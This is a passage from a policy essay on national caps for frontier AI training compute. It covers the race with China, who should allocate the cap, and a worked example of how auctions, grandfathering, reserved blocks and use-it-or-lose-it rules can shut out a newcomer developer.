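The regulator would also need a quick way to revise the cap. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest regular expert panels that would lower the limit whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. They note that the European Commission can already update the AI Act's threshold without a new law. It would be safer to write a default reduction into the original law and let a panel adjust it, because the regulator would not have to win a dispute like Schiphol's every year.

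### Would a national cap let China win?

The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped completely, it thinks China would take about a year to catch up. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American ones, by using their algorithms and by distillation (training a model on another model's output).

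Opponents of a cap reply that even a one-year lead is not much to give away, and that a lead in AI could determine who has military and economic power for decades. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, which wants the United States to slow down, and the lead would disappear sooner if Chinese developers need American models less than the group thinks.

The AI Futures Project answers that China may want to slow down too, and that an American cap could be a first step towards an agreement. It also argues that racing may not protect America's lead, because American companies cannot yet stop a determined government from stealing their models. A company that slowed development while improving its security might end up further ahead.

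The argument about theft seems to me the strongest of these, because a lead matters little if a rival can copy the leading models within weeks. But speeding up again in time to keep its lead would be harder for the United States than it sounds. A large training run takes about three months, and testing takes longer, so waiting until the lead had shrunk to three months would be too late. The government would also need good intelligence about Chinese models and would have to be willing to lift a cap it had spent years defending.

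The AI Futures Project estimates that a purely national slowdown would gain about a year at most, while an international one might gain decades. A government should therefore be wary of issuing ten-year permits under a national cap that may not last two years. A treaty would justify longer permits but would also need stronger checks. Ansari finds that the methods a treaty needs most, such as metering on the chip, are also the least developed.

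### Who should divide the cap?

Parliament or a minister should set the size of the cap, because how much risk to accept is a political decision. A ministry that sets the cap should not also divide it among developers, because it could reward a national champion or punish a company that had criticised the government, and it might be buying AI systems for the armed forces from the same developers.

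An industry body would know the most about compute, but antitrust law would be a serious obstacle. If five competitors agreed on how much each would train, that would be an agreement to limit output, which American law treats as one of the worst offences against competition. European law is similar. Good intentions are not much of a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, and refused to consider the argument that price competition would make buildings less safe.

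The American airline committees avoided this problem because the Civil Aeronautics Board had granted them immunity. Congress could grant AI developers the same immunity, but the committees' record weakens the case for it. If a government body sets the shares instead, developers that obey it have not made an agreement with each other.

An independent coordinator is the best choice, as it is at airports. It should apply published rules, and the law should set its budget so that neither the minister nor the largest developer can threaten to cut it. It would also have to keep developers' secrets. Representatives of rival companies, whom the AI Futures Project lists among the possible auditors, would learn exactly when a competitor planned to train its next model. Developers could sit on an advisory committee, as airlines do at busy European airports, provided they discuss the rules and not their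 training plans.

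## How would each rule divide the same cap among five developers?

Under the same cap, a newcomer could get enough compute for a frontier model or none at all, depending on the rule. In the example below, which uses invented figures for five hypothetical developers, the newcomer gets enough compute if the regulator reserves a block for it or auctions the whole cap. Grandfathering, or auctioning only a very small share of the cap, can shut it out.

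### Ten blocks and five developers

A regulator caps frontier compute at ten equal blocks, each large enough for one frontier run and its experiments. The table shows how much compute each developer used before the cap and how much each successive block would earn it before permit costs. All dollar figures in the example are in millions a year.

| Developer | Blocks used before the cap | Value of each successive block |
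|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 90, 80, 60, 40, 20 |
| B | 3 | 85, 70, 50, 30 |
| C | 2 | 75, 55, 35 |
| D | 1 | 65, 25 |
| E | 0 | 78, 45 |

The values fall because a developer does its most profitable work first. E, the newcomer, would earn 78 from its first block, almost twice what A earns from its fourth.

E would also take business from the others. Suppose its arrival cuts A's profit by 50 and B's, C's and D's by 30 each, or 140 in all. The next table shows how each rule would divide the blocks. The last column gives the total value of the blocks in use, before subtracting those losses.

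| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 670 |
| Trading, if incumbents ignore the losses | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 708 |
| Trading, if they count the losses | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 670 |
| Auction of all ten blocks | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 708 |
| Auction of A's fourth block only | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 670 |
| Block reserved for E, taken from A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 708 |
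| Block reserved for E, taken from D | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 683 |
| A's idle fourth block reclaimed for E | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 708 |
| A runs that block only to keep it | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 630 or less |

### Why nobody sells to E

Grandfathering gives every incumbent what it had and gives E nothing. If A then sold its fourth block to E for a price between 40 and 78, both would gain, and the total value would rise by 38 to 708. No other division does better, because the blocks would go to the ten most valuable uses.

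But an incumbent that expects to lose profit when E arrives will want compensation for that too. The least each would accept for its least valuable block is

- A: 40 + 50 = 90
- B: 50 + 30 = 80
- C: 55 + 30 = 85
- D: 65 + 30 = 95

E can pay at most 78, so no one sells. This is foreclosure, and it requires no agreement among the incumbents, although each must believe the others will refuse to sell. If B thought E was about to buy from A, B would lose 30 whether or not it sold, so it might as well offer its own block for anything above 50.

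D's price also depends on the assumption that D would still earn money from its older models after selling its only block, and so would still be hurt by E's arrival. If D had no such income to lose, it would sell for anything above 65. E would then replace D, and there would still be only four frontier developers.

### Selling the whole cap

Suppose the regulator auctions all ten blocks, everyone bids honestly, and winners pay the highest losing bid for each block. The ten winning bids run from 90 down to 50. The highest losing bid is E's 45 for a second block, so the price is 45, revenue is 450, and E wins one block.

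At least one real proposal would sell a whole cap this way. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap the production of robots and compute and sell permits to the highest bidders, who can trade them freely. The state would pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend".

To keep E out of the full auction, the incumbents would need ten bids above 78, and only three of their honest bids are that high. If they raised the other seven, E's 78 would become the highest losing bid, and they would have to pay it for every block. Their joint profit would be

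- with E in: 630 − (9 × 45) − 140 = 85
- with E out: 670 − (10 × 78) = −110

They would do much better to let E in. German mobile phone companies faced a similar choice in 2000, in an auction that could produce between four and six licence holders. *License Auctions and Market Structure* (Hoppe, Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2004) recounts that the bidding could have stopped at 63 billion marks with six winners, two of them newcomers. The four incumbents kept bidding for extra capacity, which would have squeezed the newcomers out, and then gave up. The same six companies won, but paid 35 billion marks more in total. Winning did the newcomers little good, because only four operators survived, according to *Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services* (Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues, 2011).

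### Selling one block

The result is different if the regulator auctions only A's fourth block. The block is worth 40 to A, but A would also lose 50 if E got in, so it would pay up to 90 to keep the block. A outbids E and pays 78, losing 38 instead of 50. *Allocating essential inputs* (Rey and Salant, 2024) likewise finds that, in a model with one incumbent and one challenger, the incumbent wins all of the new supply under every standard auction it examines.

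The sale would go even worse if preparing a bid cost E anything. Cramton and colleagues point out that a newcomer expecting to lose will not bid. A would then face only C's bid of 35, and the regulator would collect 35 instead of 78.

How large does a sale have to be before keeping E out stops paying? Suppose the regulator auctions the incumbents' k least valuable blocks. Shutting E out raises the price by 33, from 45 to 78, on the k − 1 blocks they would have won anyway. They also pay 78 for one more block that is worth 40 to them. The extra cost is

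33(k − 1) + 38

This is 137 for four blocks, slightly less than the 140 they would lose if E got in, but 170 for five, so they would let E in. Keeping E out of a four-block sale would probably require some collusion, because A would have to buy two overpriced blocks, partly for the others' benefit.

The yearly auction suggested earlier would offer one block in its first year and still fewer than two in its fourth, and the FAA's planned sale at LaGuardia was similarly small. When so little is for sale, incumbents can profit by buying it to keep newcomers out. The CMA recommends auctioning enough slots to reduce newcomers' disadvantage, including existing slots if necessary.

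Selling more blocks does not always help newcomers, though. Suppose two incumbents were like A, so that each valued one more block at 40 and would lose 50 if E entered. Each would prefer that the other pay to keep E out. In Hoppe and colleagues' model of this situation, E would win a single block about 38% of the time. If the regulator sold two blocks, each incumbent could buy one, and E would get nothing. The Netherlands had five incumbent mobile operators when it sold five licences, and no newcomer won one.

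A regulator could also change the result of the one-block sale by limiting holdings or giving newcomers a large enough discount. A 30% limit on holdings would bar A from bidding, since its other three blocks already put it at the limit. The next-highest incumbent, C, would bid up to 35 + 30 = 65, so E would win at that price. With a 10% newcomer discount, E could bid up to 86.7 and would still lose to A. With 15% off, it could bid up to 91.8, and would win and pay 76.5 after the discount.

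It is hard for outsiders to tell when a bidder is paying to keep a rival out. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026) reports that JetBlue won 22 LaGuardia slots with a bid of $58.5 million when Spirit Airlines went bankrupt in 2026. Nobody could tell from the price alone, about $2.7 million a slot, how much JetBlue or any other bidder valued keeping the slots from a competitor.

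### Whose block should E get?

Reserving a block for E guarantees that it can enter, but another developer has to give one up. If the block comes from A, the total is 708. If it comes from D, the total is 683 and D can no longer train frontier models, so the regulator has replaced one small developer with another.

In practice, the regulator would not know these values. If it could split blocks and took a tenth of each incumbent's holding, the total value would be 699.5, assuming a block's value divides in proportion to its size. D would then have nine-tenths of a block, which might not be enough to finish a frontier run. The regulator could avoid that by exempting D and taking slightly more from the other incumbents.

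E would be the only bidder for its reserved block and could get it for the minimum price. If a second newcomer valued the block as highly as E does, the two would bid the price up to 78, as much as A would have paid in the open sale. Cramton and colleagues use a similar model to argue that reserving licences for newcomers need not reduce government revenue.

Reserving part of the cap for newcomers can go wrong if they pay in instalments. In the 1990s the United States set aside a block of mobile spectrum for small businesses and let the winners put 10% down and pay the rest over ten years. The three highest bidders went bankrupt. One of them, NextWave, kept its licences because the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not take them back from a bankrupt company for missed payments. Most of that spectrum went unused by the public for almost ten years. If a compute regulator lets newcomers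 pay yearly, the law should state that a developer loses its permit if it misses payments, even in bankruptcy.

### If A leaves its fourth block idle

Suppose A has no good use for its fourth block this year and leaves it idle, so the total drops to 630. A has used 75% of its permits, so it fails a test that requires 80% use. If the regulator gives the block to E, the total rises to 708.

A can prevent this by running the block. It would accept a loss of up to 50 on the run to keep E out for a year, and more if it expected to need the block later. Like the large firm in Gale and O'Brien's model, it could also buy B's third block, along with the work B had planned for it. A would then be using four of its five blocks, exactly 80%, and would still have one idle.

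### What the figures leave out

**Customers.** E's arrival leaves the industry worse off once the incumbents' losses are counted, because 708 − 140 is 568, compared with 670 under grandfathering. Society still gains if customers benefit by more than the shortfall of 102. Customers gain at least 140 if the incumbents lose that amount by cutting their prices, but they may gain very little if E wins them over at the old prices.

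Airport evidence also suggests that the division with the highest total may not be best for customers. *Competition and Welfare in Airport Slot Allocation* estimates that total welfare would be lower under something like an auction than under the present 80% rule, because the extra flights under the 80% rule increase competition. The result reverses if the social cost of carbon is high enough, and extra frontier training may have a high social cost too.

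A looser cap would not necessarily help customers either. *Competition for Scarce Resources* (Eső, Nocke and White, 2007) models identical firms that all need the same input. When the input is very scarce, the firms end up the same size. When there is more of it, one firm buys a large share and leaves part of that share unused, and total output can fall.

**Risk.** Moving a block from A to E adds 38 to the total. If E's training would cause more than 38 a year in extra expected harm to the public, the block should stay with A. A risk multiplier could account for some of this harm, though it might leave E with too little compute for a frontier run.

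**False bidding.** Developers might not bid honestly in the full auction. If A bids honestly, it wins three blocks at 45 and makes 95, before any loss from E's arrival. If it bid for only two, the price would fall to 35 and A would make 100. The third block, worth 60 to A, would go to E as its second, worth 45, and the total would fall to 693. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) shows that single-price auctions generally have this problem when bidders want several units, because a bid for one more unit can raise the price of all the others. Here it helps the newcomer, E, although A might bid differently if a larger E would cost it more than 50.

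A Vickrey auction, in which each winner pays the value of the rival bids it displaces, would remove A's reason to understate its demand. But it would also make E much cheaper for the incumbents to exclude. Excluding E would lower their joint profit from 130 to 123, a loss of 7 instead of 195. A regulator more worried about foreclosure than about understated bids should therefore charge everyone the same price.

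**Future years.** A may have to keep paying to exclude E. Suppose it buys back its fourth block on a three-year permit, overpaying by 38 a year. A year later D fails, and D's block comes up for sale. A fifth block is worth only 20 to A, so even after adding the 50 it would lose if E entered, A would bid at most 70, and E would win. A would have overpaid by 114 over three years to avoid a single year's loss of 50. *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations* (Krishna, 1993) shows that when capacity arrives in stages, the prospect of later sales can lead an incumbent to block entry only at the last stage. A published timetable of future sales would help A see this before it bids. But if the only block for sale each year is A's own fourth, on a one-year permit, A can overpay by 38 to avoid losing 50 every time, and E may never get in.
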